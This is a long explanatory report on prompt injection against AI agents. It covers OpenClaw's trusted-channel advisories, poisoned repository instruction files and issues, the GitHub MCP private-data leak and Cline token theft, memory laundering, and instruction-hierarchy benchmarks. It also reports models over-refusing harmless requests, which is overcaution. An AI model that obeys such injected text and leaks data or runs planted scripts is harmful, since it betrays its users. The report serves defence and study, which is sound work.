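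The advisories published in April and May concern system events, which are short notices that OpenClaw gives the agent as things happen. It labels the trusted ones "System:". A program can, for example, send a wake webhook that rouses the agent and passes it text. OSV's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, describes how OpenClaw promoted that text to the trusted channel instead of treating it as an untrusted event. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.4.2 and is rated 8.5 (high). The developers fixed it in 2026.4.8 and retested that boundary before publishing the advisory.

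Callers of these webhooks had to authenticate. Suppose the bookkeeper's accounting service wakes the assistant whenever an invoice arrives and includes the supplier's note. The service presents a valid token and reports the note accurately. Before the fix, the note would have reached the model as a trusted statement from the system.

On the same day, 9 April, OpenClaw disclosed a similar flaw involving programs that run in the background. An agent can start a long job and do other work until a system event reports that the job has finished. That report may include the program's output, which may contain text from a downloaded file or a web page. The developers had already created a less trusted kind of event for these reports, but OpenClaw did not use it for programs on the local machine. According to GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026), this allowed prompt injection into later turns, when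 the bookkeeper might be asking about something unrelated. OSV's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 7.3, also high.

Versions of OpenClaw before 2026.4.10 also placed the names of agent hooks in trusted system events. Agent hooks let outside events trigger the agent, and an external caller could supply their names. A programmer might easily overlook this because a name looks like a label rather than content, but nothing limited the name to a single word. Corgea's *Agent hook events could enqueue trusted system events from unsanitized external input* describes a fix in which the gateway sanitises the names and marks the events as untrusted. Sanitising removes characters that could disrupt the format, and the untrusted mark removes authority that the names should never have had. The security firm VulnCheck rated the flaw 9.3, which is critical, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-43534*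 (2026).

A further case in versions before 2026.4.20 suggests why the problem kept returning. A webhook could start a separate agent run, whose output then went to the owner's main session. Corgea's *Isolated cron awareness events were recorded as trusted system events* traces the flaw to code that failed to attach "trusted: false" to the output, which then appeared as a trusted event. Here, at least, an event counted as trusted unless a programmer remembered to mark it otherwise, so every new route into the system was another chance to forget. With the opposite default, the same mistake would have mislabelled a genuine notice as untrusted, which would have done much less harm.

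The severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws was worst. The Slack topic flaw scored 3.7 and the hook name flaw 9.3, although both labeled an outsider's words as trusted. OpenClaw rated the missing setting low severity, while OSV's *CVE-2026-44999* (2026) rates it medium, at 6.3. The scores differ partly because some flaws were easier for an outsider to reach, and because the Slack score uses an older version of the scoring system. But the harm also depends on how readily the model follows an outsider's instructions and which tools the owner has enabled, and scorers have to make assumptions about both.

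### An owner flag that the caller could set

Corgea's *MCP loopback owner context is derived from server-issued bearer tokens* describes a flaw in ordinary program code that could be exploited without tricking a model. OpenClaw reserves some operations for the owner. One route to them used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, and accepted connections from programs on the same machine. The gateway decided whether a request came from the owner by reading a header in the request, so a caller who was not the owner could pass as the owner by setting that header.

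The flaw affected versions up to 2026.4.21. Since 2026.4.22, the gateway has issued one token to the owner and a different one to everybody else, and it identifies callers by the token they present. It no longer sends or relies on the old header. OSV's *CVE-2026-44118* (2026), which rates the flaw 8.5, describes the tokens as what a caller could spoof. That seems to confuse the fix with the flaw, perhaps because the advisory's title describes how the software behaves after the fix.

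An earlier flaw in Discord moderation was similar. When the assistant handled a request to suspend, kick or ban someone, OpenClaw took the requester's identity from the request's parameters instead of the gateway's own record. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27484* (2026) explains that a member who was not an administrator could therefore request these actions by supplying a false identity. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.2.17, and OSV's *CVE-2026-27484* (2026) rates its severity as low (2.3). The assistant handled these requests by calling a tool, and a model normally fills in a tool's parameters, so a member might have needed only to persuade the model to enter someone else's identity.

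Authentication can solve the problem of forged metadata because a token identifies the caller to the gateway. The wake webhook's caller was already authenticated, but that did not establish who had written the text. A developer who treats both problems as failures of identity might add signatures to every webhook and still leave the supplier's note in the trusted channel.

### What a trusted field may contain

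The comment in inbound-meta.ts, without its exception, amounts to a strict rule that a trusted field may not contain any string an outsider can choose. Outsiders can still influence a trusted field. For example, the supplier determines whether the chat type is "direct" or "group" by writing to the assistant privately or in the group. But the supplier can only select between values that the developers wrote in advance, and neither value can contain an instruction.

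A group title such as "Shipping updates" is short, clean and harmless in a trusted block, but it still fails this test because an outsider could later put a different sentence in the same field. Filters and length limits restrict how an outsider writes that sentence, but they can't exclude sentences altogether, because a useful title has to be a sentence or something like one.

In OpenClaw, the rule existed only as a comment. The developers who broke it for Discord changed the comment and wrote a test to confirm that the topic appeared in the trusted block. An automated check written by someone else might have caught the violation.

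GitHub offers such a check in CodeQL, its tool for finding security flaws in source code. CodeQL's *System prompt injection* documents a query that looks for user-controlled data in system messages, developer messages and tool descriptions. The query uses taint tracking, which marks data from an untrusted source and everything derived from it. If a program reads a value from a web request, stores it in a variable and joins it to a longer string, the whole string is marked. The query reports an error if marked data reaches one of those messages or descriptions, and shows the path it took. GitHub gives the query a severity of 7.8 and includes it in its standard code-scanning set for JavaScript.

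GitHub's main example is a chat service that lets visitors choose a persona. The program takes the persona from the web address and adds it to the end of a system message that tells the model whom to act as. A visitor can supply a paragraph of instructions in place of a persona. GitHub suggests two repairs:

1. Keep the system message fixed, with an explanation of how to use the persona, and send the visitor's text in a user message.
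2. Compare the visitor's text with a fixed list (pirate, teacher or poet) and reject anything else.

The first repair matches OpenAI's advice to developers and has the same limits. The second repair is another form of OpenClaw's rule. Once the visitor's text has matched "pirate", the visitor has only selected one of the developer's own words, and that word can safely go in the system message.

In another of GitHub's examples, the description of a search tool includes a visitor's topic. The model reads that description along with the operator's rules, so an instruction there can steer it in the same way, even though developers may not think of a tool description as part of the prompt.

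The CodeQL query would probably have missed several of OpenClaw's flaws. A Slack topic arrives in a reply from Slack's servers, so the query would catch it only if CodeQL treated such replies as user-controlled. System events wait in a queue before reaching the model, and a tool that reads source code can easily lose track of data there. The messages between sessions went into the user role, where the query's advice would put them. The forged owner header never reached a prompt. The query is still worth running because it catches the simplest form of the mistake before anyone installs the software, but it cannot show that a program's trusted fields contain no untrusted content.

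### Why injection alone does not count as a vulnerability

OpenClaw's developers normally close a report without action if it shows only that injected text made the assistant misbehave. To count as a vulnerability, an attack must also get past a control, such as a login, a tool policy or the sandbox that limits what a program can reach. This policy looks inconsistent with a list of advisories about text in the wrong channel.

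The two are more compatible than they seem. Someone who reports that the model obeyed a supplier's email is describing the behaviour of a model that OpenClaw did not build, and often identifies no faulty line of code. But if the gateway labelled the email "System:", the developers can find and repair that fault. The Slack advisory makes the same distinction, calling prompt injection a documented risk and treating the flaw as something that increased it.

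The missing trust setting is the hardest case to fit under the policy. The developers say it did not directly bypass the login, the tool policy or the sandbox, the three controls listed in the policy, but they published an advisory anyway. Under an earlier edition of the documentation, a bypass of "another documented boundary" also qualified, and that phrase seems to cover the trust labels.

OpenClaw gives two main reasons for the policy. The first is that each gateway serves a single owner or a team whose members trust one another. Everyone who can message the assistant shares its powers, so a colleague who gets it to delete a file is using access that the owner gave them. This is a reasonable answer for colleagues, but it does not cover the supplier, who is outside the team and reaches the assistant only because it reads the bookkeeper's mail.

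The second reason does apply to the supplier. The developers decide first who may talk to the assistant, then where it may act. They consider the model last and "assume the model can be manipulated", so each new demonstration of a manipulated model confirms what they already assume. In their threat model, they rate the remaining risk from direct prompt injection as critical, even though they place such reports out of scope.

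OpenClaw's documentation has become somewhat more optimistic about models. The May 2026 edition described instructions in the system prompt as "soft guidance only". The September edition says that choosing a strong model provides meaningful protection, and cites a contest in which 0.5 percent of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent also hid the harmful action from its user, so the share of attacks that led to harmful actions may have been higher. The same page reports success rates above 80 percent for attackers who adapt to a defence, and still tells owners to rely on hard controls for anything they cannot accept losing.

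The policy's weak point is that many of those hard controls are off by default. OpenClaw's default for a single trusted owner lets the assistant run commands on the host machine without asking for approval. The developers say this is intentional, for convenience. Sandboxing is also optional according to the page on prompt injection, although a diagram in the threat model labels it the default. If an installation has no sandbox and no approval step, an attack has no control to bypass, so it isn't a vulnerability by the project's definition.

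A supplier's email could therefore arrive correctly wrapped and still lead the bookkeeper's assistant to run a harmful command, and there would be no bug to fix. OpenClaw has settings that would have stopped the command or limited its damage, but she would have had to know about them and turn them on before the email came.

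## Workspace files: repository text, instruction files and saved memory

Software such as OpenClaw's gateway can mark an email as it arrives. A file in the user's project folder may have been there for weeks, next to the user's own work, and people tend to trust it for that reason alone. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm employs a developer who maintains a small program for importing invoices. The developer downloads an open-source library that reads PDF invoices, opens it in a coding agent and asks the agent to connect it to the program. The agent is now working among several hundred files that nobody at the firm wrote.

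### What a clone and a signed commit prove

The library is in a repository, a folder of files with a history of changes that the program Git records. The developer clones (copies) it from GitHub, a company that hosts repositories, over an encrypted connection. The connection proves that GitHub delivered the files, and if the repository is private, the developer's login proves that the developer may read it. Neither proves who wrote the files.

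Git records each change as a commit with an author's name, but whoever makes the commit can type any name. A signature is much better evidence because it covers a fingerprint of every file in the project at that moment, the author line and a reference to the previous commit. Changing any of these afterwards invalidates the signature, so a valid signature shows that someone holding a certain key signed this exact version.

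A signed commit does not show who first wrote each sentence. Most lines in the signed version may be old and written by other people, and the latest change may include a paragraph from a forum or a stranger's contribution. A model may also have written the change. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 proposed changes to files that instruct coding agents and found explicit signs of AI authorship or assistance in 963 of them, about a third. Even a maintainer who wrote every word has no authority over an agent at the bookkeeper's firm, just as the supplier's finance director has none.

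### Files that the agent loads as instructions

To a coding agent, most files in a repository are data. The agent opens them when a task requires it, and the model receives their contents as tool output. But the agent's software looks for a few files by name and presents them to the model as instructions. These include AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules, which belongs to the code editor Cursor. They typically explain how to build the project, which style to follow and which folders to leave alone. Anyone with write access to these files can change the instructions the agent receives.

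*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes how two popular agents deliver these files. Anthropic's Claude Code places CLAUDE.md in a user message directly after the system prompt, with an introduction stating that the instructions override the model's default behaviour and that the model must follow them exactly. OpenAI's Codex CLI also uses a user message, and wraps AGENTS.md in a tag named INSTRUCTIONS. This gives the file a stronger position than it has under OpenAI's Model Spec, which treats it as a tool output.

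Claude Code looks for instructions in four places, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026):

| File | Intended use | Who can normally change it |
|---|---|---|
| Managed policy | Standards for a whole organisation | The organisation's administrators |
| User file | One person's defaults for every project | That person |
| Project file | The structure, commands and rules of one project | Anyone who can commit to the repository or get a maintainer to accept a change |
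| Local project file | Private preferences for one project | The person working on that copy |

Claude Code and Codex CLI both put the user file, which holds the developer's own preferences, in the same message as the project file, which holds the library's rules. Claude Code has a setting that loads only the managed policy. This keeps out untrusted project instructions, but it also discards any useful guidance the project contains.

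Agents give these files a lot of weight even when nobody is attacking. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Xu and Wu gave Claude Code and Codex CLI instruction files that no longer matched the code. The agents followed the outdated file in about 90 percent of their choices. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2 to 91.4 percent. A maintainer can therefore correct the problem easily, but the result also suggests that an attacker could strongly influence an agent's choices by adding a sentence to the right file.

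### A public issue that exposed private repositories

Outsiders can't normally edit a repository's files directly, but on many public repositories anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, which is a post that reports a bug or requests a feature. Agents read these posts as part of their work on the project.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user had connected Claude to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. The user had a public repository and several private ones. The researchers posted an issue containing instructions for the agent on the public repository, as any stranger could have done. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it followed those instructions. It read private repositories and put some of their contents into a proposed change to the public one, where anybody could see them. The exposed details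 included the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The agent could do this because the user's login covered both the public and the private repositories. Invariant Labs stresses that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub alone could not fix the problem with a server patch. By default, Claude's desktop app asked the user to approve each tool call, which gave them a chance to stop the leak, but many users choose to allow every call and stop watching. The demonstration used Claude 4 Opus, so it is weak evidence about how current models would respond to the same issue.

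Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session. Software can enforce this rule by comparing the repository named in each call with the one named before, and the rule would have blocked the demonstrated attack whether or not the model was misled. But it would also hinder our developer, whose task involves both the library and the firm's own program, and it would not stop an issue from steering the agent's work within a single repository.

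In August 2025, GitHub began scanning what agents send to public repositories through the server and blocking any exposed secrets, such as passwords and access keys. A salary is not that kind of secret, so the scan would probably have missed the details in the demonstration. In December 2025, GitHub added an optional lockdown mode, which shows the agent content from a public repository only if the content's author has push access (permission to change the repository directly).

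Lockdown mode comes unusually close to checking who wrote a text instead of which channel delivered it. GitHub can do this because it records which account posted each issue, although a trusted collaborator can still quote a stranger. The restriction makes the mode much less useful for some projects. GitHub lists issue triage (sorting new reports) among the tasks that the mode protects, but an agent in lockdown cannot read bug reports from the general public, which are often the ones that need sorting.

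OSV's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) reports a flaw in this protection. In versions from 0.22.0 until 1.1.2, a server that handled several users ran its lockdown checks with the first user's credentials. This was a small confused deputy problem, because one user's access rights determined what the server looked up for another. GitHub also advises users to grant the server only the permissions it needs. A login restricted to the public repository would have prevented the malicious issue from exposing private data.

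### Cline's triage agent and the stolen release token

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an automated job in which Claude read and sorted incoming issues. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands while analysing it, according to *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of what followed (Rizwan, 2026).

The job could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not change the code. However, it shared a cache of temporary build files with the nightly job that published new versions of Cline. An attacker who controlled the triage agent could tamper with those files and reach the publishing credentials. Khan (2026), who found the flaw, writes in *Clinejection* that the nightly credentials had the same access as those for ordinary releases. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore have sent malware to millions of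 developers.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing until he published his findings on 9 February. The developers removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing the credentials. They deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, so the exposed one kept working. On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool with an added step that installed OpenClaw. The release stayed available for about eight hours. Rizwan reports that it contained no malicious code and that nobody took any user data.

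Rizwan does not explain how that person obtained the token. It was probably through the flaw in the triage job. The timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* includes a suspicious account that opened and closed several test issues on Cline's repository in January. Khan probably did not open them, because he writes in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database that he confirmed the flaw on a copy of the repository.

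Cline has removed the AI triage jobs, and any future replacement will have read-only operations and no shell. Its publishing jobs no longer use the cache or long-lived npm tokens. Each npm release also carries a cryptographic attestation that links it to a source commit and a run of the publishing job. Checking for this attestation would have exposed the February release, which came from no such run. It would have helped less against an attacker who tampered with the cache, because Cline's genuine job would have built the altered release and correctly attested to it. Removing the cache from the publishing jobs closes that route.

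### How often poisoned files succeed

Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, planted a request to run a harmless script in open-source projects, then asked an agent to explain each project. They placed the request in AGENTS.md, in documentation such as the README (a project's introductory page) or in source code. They split the attack success rate into two parts:

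attack success rate = R × C

R is the share of sessions in which the agent opens the file, and C is the share of those sessions in which it then runs the script. For READMEs in projects with the simplest structure, R was 92.1 percent and C was 47.6 percent, so the success rate was about 44 percent. R is always 100 percent for AGENTS.md because the software loads it automatically, and AGENTS.md had the highest success rate of the three locations.

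The researchers tested only one model, gpt-oss-120b, and their rates varied a lot between experiments. On the same ten repositories, a request in the README succeeded in 25.7 percent of sessions in one experiment. In another, the agent complied in less than a tenth of the sessions in which it read a request at the start of the file. The ranking of locations is therefore more informative than the rates.

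An attacker can also take control through an ordinary file without persuading the model of anything. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid data-stealing code in the configuration and test files of 20 real repositories and ran Codex, with the model GPT-5.4, on them 1,920 times. The theft succeeded in 45.5 percent of runs when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, but in 8.6 percent when the user asked it to fix a bug. The agent tended to inspect installation files for problems, but treated test files as something to run. A user who asks an agent to run the tests delegates authority to whatever the tests contain, and few users will have read them.

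The success of attacks through instruction files seems to depend on what the attacker wants the agent to do. In *Poisoned Skills* (2026), altered skill files, which explain how to perform particular tasks, succeeded 45 percent of the time on average, with roughly fivefold differences between models. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) reports consistently high success in getting agents to use a software package the attacker chose.

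But Santos de Moura and Güler (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, found little effect when CLAUDE.md told agents to leave out security checks. The share of secure code changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. The difference may be that an instruction to use a particular package looks like normal project guidance, while leaving out a security check goes against habits the model learned in training. Agents that flagged the file as an attack still wrote some vulnerable code.

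Attacks that people have posted on GitHub succeed less often than those in many laboratory tests. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 of them once each on five models, with simulated tools. The four larger models never carried out an injected instruction, but a small, fast one did so about one time in five. Small models are the natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue, as Cline's did. Claude Opus returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, blocking the user's legitimate task along with the attack.

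### Reviewing instruction files

No tool can check whether a sentence in AGENTS.md is true or safe the way a compiler can reject faulty code, so projects depend on people reading the changes. Yang and colleagues found that 71.9 percent of changes to instruction files received no substantive review. One reason may be that 69 percent arrived as part of a larger change, usually alongside code that also needed checking. The true share is probably higher than 71.9 percent, since the sample included only changes that had at least one comment from someone other than the author.

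The researchers gave three coding agents the full repositories and compared their reviews with 1,962 concerns that people had raised. The agents found between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of those concerns. Many of the concerns were about missing, wrong or outdated content, so the figures don't measure how well the agents would spot a planted instruction. But they suggest that our developer's firm should not leave the review to another agent.

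Writing a security rule into the instruction file helps somewhat. When Day and colleagues added an AGENTS.md file that forbade running scripts found in the repository, successful attacks through the README fell from 25.7 to 10.2 percent. Zhu and colleagues found that security rules made Codex warn its users more often but did not significantly reduce successful attacks, partly because the warning often came too late, as it had with Manus. A program outside the model can apply such rules more reliably. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a system that turns AGENTS.md rules into automatic checks, which raised compliance to 88.3 percent from 67.0 percent when the rules appeared only in the prompt. Neither method guarantees compliance, and an attacker who can edit AGENTS.md can easily remove the rules.

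### Asking the user to trust a folder

When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder, most coding agents ask whether the developer trusts it. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* compared these prompts in the command-line agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. In all four, the default answer was yes, and accepting let the repository start its own programs with the user's full privileges. Only Gemini CLI listed those programs by name.

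Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability, arguing that a user who accepts the prompt consents to the project's whole configuration. That position is coherent, but the prompt in Claude Code asked whether the user had created the project or trusted it. Our developer could honestly answer yes about a well-known library without knowing what it was about to start. Anthropic now documents a separate approval prompt for servers that a project defines, although some sessions skip it. Automated jobs may have nobody to ask, and Adversa AI found that Claude Code's trust prompt never appeared in them.

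Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) shows that code from a trusted repository can run before the developer types anything. Codex asks for a second approval before it runs a project's hooks, which are commands set to run at certain points in a session, and it asks again if a hook's definition changes. But the definition can call a script elsewhere in the repository, and Codex does not check whether that script has changed. Datadog also found another way for a project to start a program without a second approval. It advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script.

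According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, a user who approves a folder in Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI also approves every future change to it. If our developer trusted the library in March, that approval also covers anything added in June by its maintainers or by an intruder with a maintainer's password. A signed commit identifies an exact version but doesn't give anyone permission to run it. Tying each approval to an exact version, as Codex partly does for hooks, would stop later changes from being approved automatically, but developers would face a new approval request after many updates and might soon stop reading the requests.

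Adversa AI, Datadog and Mindgard work in security and have a commercial interest in the problem. But their basic finding does not depend on their judgement, because Anthropic also accepts that a project's code may run once the user trusts the folder.

### Read-only access

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code starts with read-only permissions in manual mode and needs the user's approval to edit a file or run most commands. Interactive terminal sessions now normally start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe.

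Read-only access to GitHub would have stopped the leak in Invariant Labs' demonstration, because the agent had to write to the public repository to expose anything. At Cline, read-only access to the code did not help, because the triage job also had a shell and a shared cache, which gave an attacker another way to affect releases. Rizwan concludes that giving a model shell access while it processes untrusted text is equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access. The restriction has to cover everything the agent can reach. Even then, the agent can pass on a false claim to its user, or save it for later if it has a memory.

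### How a stranger's text becomes the agent's own note

Many assistants keep a memory, a set of notes that they write and then read in later sessions. Suppose the bookkeeper asks her assistant to summarise the supplier's email, and it saves a note that this supplier's payments go to a new account. Three weeks later she asks it to prepare the month's payments. The assistant finds the note, with no sign that the information came from an email. Security researchers call this laundering, because the text has lost the record of its untrusted origin.

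In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often saved memories misattribute outside content to the user. They had several small open models condense web pages, messages and tool results into memories, without telling the models to keep track of sources. In one set of tests, at least 95.8 percent of the memories presented outside content as if it came from the user's own history or habits. An agent using one model's memories later carried out the attacker's unauthorised action in 93.3 percent of one group of synthetic cases. Larger models might write more careful memories. A filter would have had little to find, because the memories did not need to contain anything that looked like an attack.

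They propose that a summary should never have more authority than its source. They rank sources from unknown, through external text, tool results and user history, to content the user has confirmed and finally the system itself. For a claim q in a memory, the rule is:

authority(q) ≤ the lowest authority among the sources that support q

The supplier's account number would still rank as external text, however confidently the assistant had restated it. The assistant could mention the number, but before it could make a payment, the user would have to confirm that specific payment and the software would have to record the confirmation. This rule blocked every unauthorised high-risk action in the researchers' tests. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the rule refuses all such actions without a recorded confirmation and the tests assumed that the software had labelled each source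 correctly.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes two ways besides summarizing that an item's origin can be lost. A trusted tool may repeat a stranger's words, or several untrusted messages may appear to confirm one another. The paper proposes that software record a fixed origin for each item when saving it, based on the channel through which it arrived and never on its wording, so that the text of an email can't make the email trusted. But the scheme counts authenticated user input as trusted, so an email that the bookkeeper pastes into the chat would be saved as trusted input from her.

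An agent without a memory feature can also launder text. When a session grows too long for the model's input, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary, a step called compaction. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) traced attacks on released coding agents from the planted text, through the summary, to an action that the agent executed. Developers can add a check where a memory feature selects what to save, whereas compaction has to process the whole conversation.

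These errors do not require an attacker. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites research in which models in ordinary runs recorded permissions that the conversation had never granted. If the bookkeeper approved a single change of bank details, a carelessly worded note could record that as a standing approval.

### OpenClaw's origin classes

OpenClaw keeps its memories in text files, with an index that stores metadata about each passage. Its documentation lists four origin classes for these passages: owner, agent, untrusted and system. The class is stored outside the text, so a false statement in a passage that it came from the owner cannot change its class. The class also never defaults to "owner", which is safer and the opposite of the default behind the April webhook flaw.

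A second measure deals with summaries. Once a tool has returned something from the network, OpenClaw taints everything the assistant writes for the rest of that turn and classes it as untrusted for memory. If the assistant fetches the supplier's email and restates the account number in its own words, the restatement is untrusted too. This is crude, because it also taints sentences unrelated to the email, but OpenClaw doesn't have to work out which words influenced which. CaMeL attempts that finer tracking for single values.

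OpenClaw then applies the classes when it consolidates its memories, periodically condensing recent material into lasting notes. It removes untrusted and system passages before it builds the prompt for the model that writes those notes. The supplier's claim therefore doesn't reach the model at this stage, so the model can't rewrite it as a note that appears trusted. When notes merge, the software combines the records of which sessions they came from, without relying on the model to track them. The filtering also prevents true and useful facts from outside, such as a supplier's new opening hours, from becoming lasting notes by this route. Xu and colleagues' rule would keep such facts and limit only what they can authorise.

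OpenClaw's documentation acknowledges that the exclusions do not stop a tool with the necessary access from writing directly to a memory file, and many OpenClaw assistants can write files. It also acknowledges that another memory plugin or a later conversation can bring the same information back. The developers have checked formal models of their riskiest authorisation and isolation designs, but they point out that this does not verify the actual code.

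The taint mark seems to have limits. According to the documentation, it follows a network result within a single turn. If the bookkeeper replies "thanks, please remember that", a new turn begins, and the assistant might restate the account number without fetching anything. Reading a README from a repository our developer cloned last month may not count as a network result either, because the file is already on the local disk, even though a stranger wrote it.

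Cleaning up afterwards is harder still. OpenClaw has a command that removes a chosen session's memories and stops OpenClaw's import routines from restoring them. The command covers only entries the software has tracked, so the owner has to look separately for direct edits and untracked paraphrases. If the assistant has copied the supplier's account number into a file of its own, the bookkeeper will have to find that copy herself.

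## Tests of whether models respect the source of an instruction

A record of where text came from protects an agent only if the software or the model acts on that record. OpenClaw's code acts on it when consolidating memories. For most emails and files, however, the software only labels the text, and the model may follow instructions in the text despite the label. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving a model two conflicting instructions from sources of different rank and checking which one it follows.

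### How OpenAI trained a model to rank instructions

By 2024, chat models received system messages, user messages and tool results under separate markers. But Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that models often gave a developer's rules no more weight than a stranger's text. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed training models to put system messages first, then user messages, then third-party content such as web pages. OpenAI later built its Model Spec around a longer version of this ranking.

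A model that ignored all lower-ranking instructions would resist many attacks but be useless. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the chatbot should do so. Wallace and colleagues therefore separated lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher-ranking ones from those that don't, and generated training examples of both.

In "The Instruction Hierarchy" (2024), Wallace et al. trained a model to rank instructions by their source. For compatible instructions, they had a language model write requests with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split each request up. They placed the parts at different levels of the ranking and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come in the system message. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one, or to refuse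 if it had no other way to proceed. To cover web browsing, they trained a second model to write misleading instructions, inserted these into search results, and trained the first model to give the answer it would have given without them.

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a copy trained similarly but without them. Robustness improved on every main test, by up to 63 percent. It also improved, by up to 34 percent, against kinds of attack they had deliberately left out of the training data, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. This suggests that the model had learned more than a list of known attacks. Training also worked far better than describing the ranking in the system message.

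The trained model followed ordinary, non-conflicting instructions almost as well as the copy, but it more often refused harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks and harmless questions about its system message. Wallace and colleagues expected little effect in normal use because they had designed both sets of prompts to provoke mistaken refusals.

For tool results, Wallace and colleagues made a simplifying assumption that matters more for agents. They treated every instruction found while browsing or using a tool as conflicting with the user's wishes, and trained the model to ignore it. OpenAI's Model Spec, by contrast, now allows for delegation. Wallace and colleagues listed the assumption as something to refine, and also suggested marking each message's level inside the network, which is the idea behind provenance-aware transformers.

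Later researchers have mostly kept the approach and added to it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations nearer the top as more serious. It compares the ranking to an old rule in secure computing that a low-ranking source may not write to a higher level. More levels let a developer draw finer distinctions between message slots, but they don't help when a slot contains someone else's words.

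### IH-Benchmark

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tests two kinds of conflict. In 499 scenarios, the system message sets a rule and the user asks for something that would break it. In another 1,824, the user makes a harmless request, such as asking for a summary of recent emails, and a tool result contains an instruction the user did not give. Some of the tool scenarios start from a prepared conversation. In others, the model works as a coding agent, a shop assistant or a health support agent in a simulated environment, where its actions have lasting effects.

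A model passes a conflict scenario if it keeps to the higher-ranking instruction. The researchers, who work at the AI security company HiddenLayer, ran 32 configurations five times each. A configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once. These are the average pass rates:

| What the lower-ranking text tries to change | System message against user (%) | User against tool result (%) |
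|---|---|---|
| Format or wording of the answer | 84.5 | 49.8 |
| Accuracy of the facts | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| What the model discloses | 82.0 | 80.3 |
| Which actions the model takes | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Details of a permitted action | 91.5 | 76.7 |
| Topic the model may discuss | 93.8 | Not tested |
| The task itself | Not tested | 66.6 |
| Average | 84.6 | 69.6 |

The overall scores, which give the two kinds of conflict equal weight, run from 97.8 percent for GPT 5.4 at medium reasoning effort to 32.9 percent for Qwen 3 235B. Qwen scored only 20.5 percent on an earlier version of the benchmark, mainly because that version counted every scenario equally and had over three times as many tool scenarios, where Qwen did worst. The score for the kind of conflict likely to arise in a product is therefore more useful to its developer than the overall score.

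The two scores can differ widely for one model. Grok 4.20 with reasoning followed the system message in 92.7 percent of conflicts with users, but followed the user's request in only 61.2 percent of conflicts with tool results. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with tool results (100.0 percent) than with users (90.2 percent). A firm that tests only whether its assistant obeys the operator's rules therefore learns little about whether a supplier's email could steer the assistant.

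Models were worst at resisting instructions to make small changes to the answer, such as adding a disclaimer. The contrast was sharper in the earlier version, with 37 configurations, where models resisted an instruction to close all of a company's other open support tickets 97.2 percent of the time, but an instruction to misstate a minor detail only 50.1 percent of the time. McCauley and colleagues suggest that models have learned to be wary of destructive or unauthorised actions but give small edits little scrutiny.

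A model that reliably tracked who wrote each sentence should resist a stranger's request for a disclaimer about as often as a stranger's request for a purchase. Ye and colleagues suspect that models partly rely on recognising attacks. The gap fits that explanation but does not prove it, because a model might correctly identify the disclaimer request as a stranger's and still follow it because it seems harmless.

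Even a small factual change can be harmful. If the bookkeeper asks for a summary of a supplier's invoice, one altered account number could cost the firm the whole payment. The benchmark covers altered, omitted and invented details, because a judge can check the summary against the original. It does little to test for summaries that are accurate in every sentence but make a doubtful supplier sound dependable. Such a summary could influence her decision just as much, but emphasis is hard to grade as pass or fail.

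McCauley and colleagues also varied how strongly the system message warned the model about tool results. The average pass rate was 63.4 percent with no warning, 69.3 percent with a brief one and 76.2 percent with a detailed one. Grok 4.20 with reasoning rose from 31.0 to 88.9 percent, so it could evidently make the distinction when warned. Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5 percent regardless of the warning. Reasoning also helped, at least for GPT 5.4, which scored 81.2 percent on tool conflicts without reasoning and 97.2 percent at medium effort.

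In all these scenarios, the message slot correctly identifies who wrote the text. The conflicting requests in user messages come from the user, and the outsider's text is always in a tool result. This makes the scores easy to interpret, but they don't measure how a model would handle the pasted article in OpenAI's example, where a stranger's postscript is part of the user's own message.

### A public contest with 272,000 attempts

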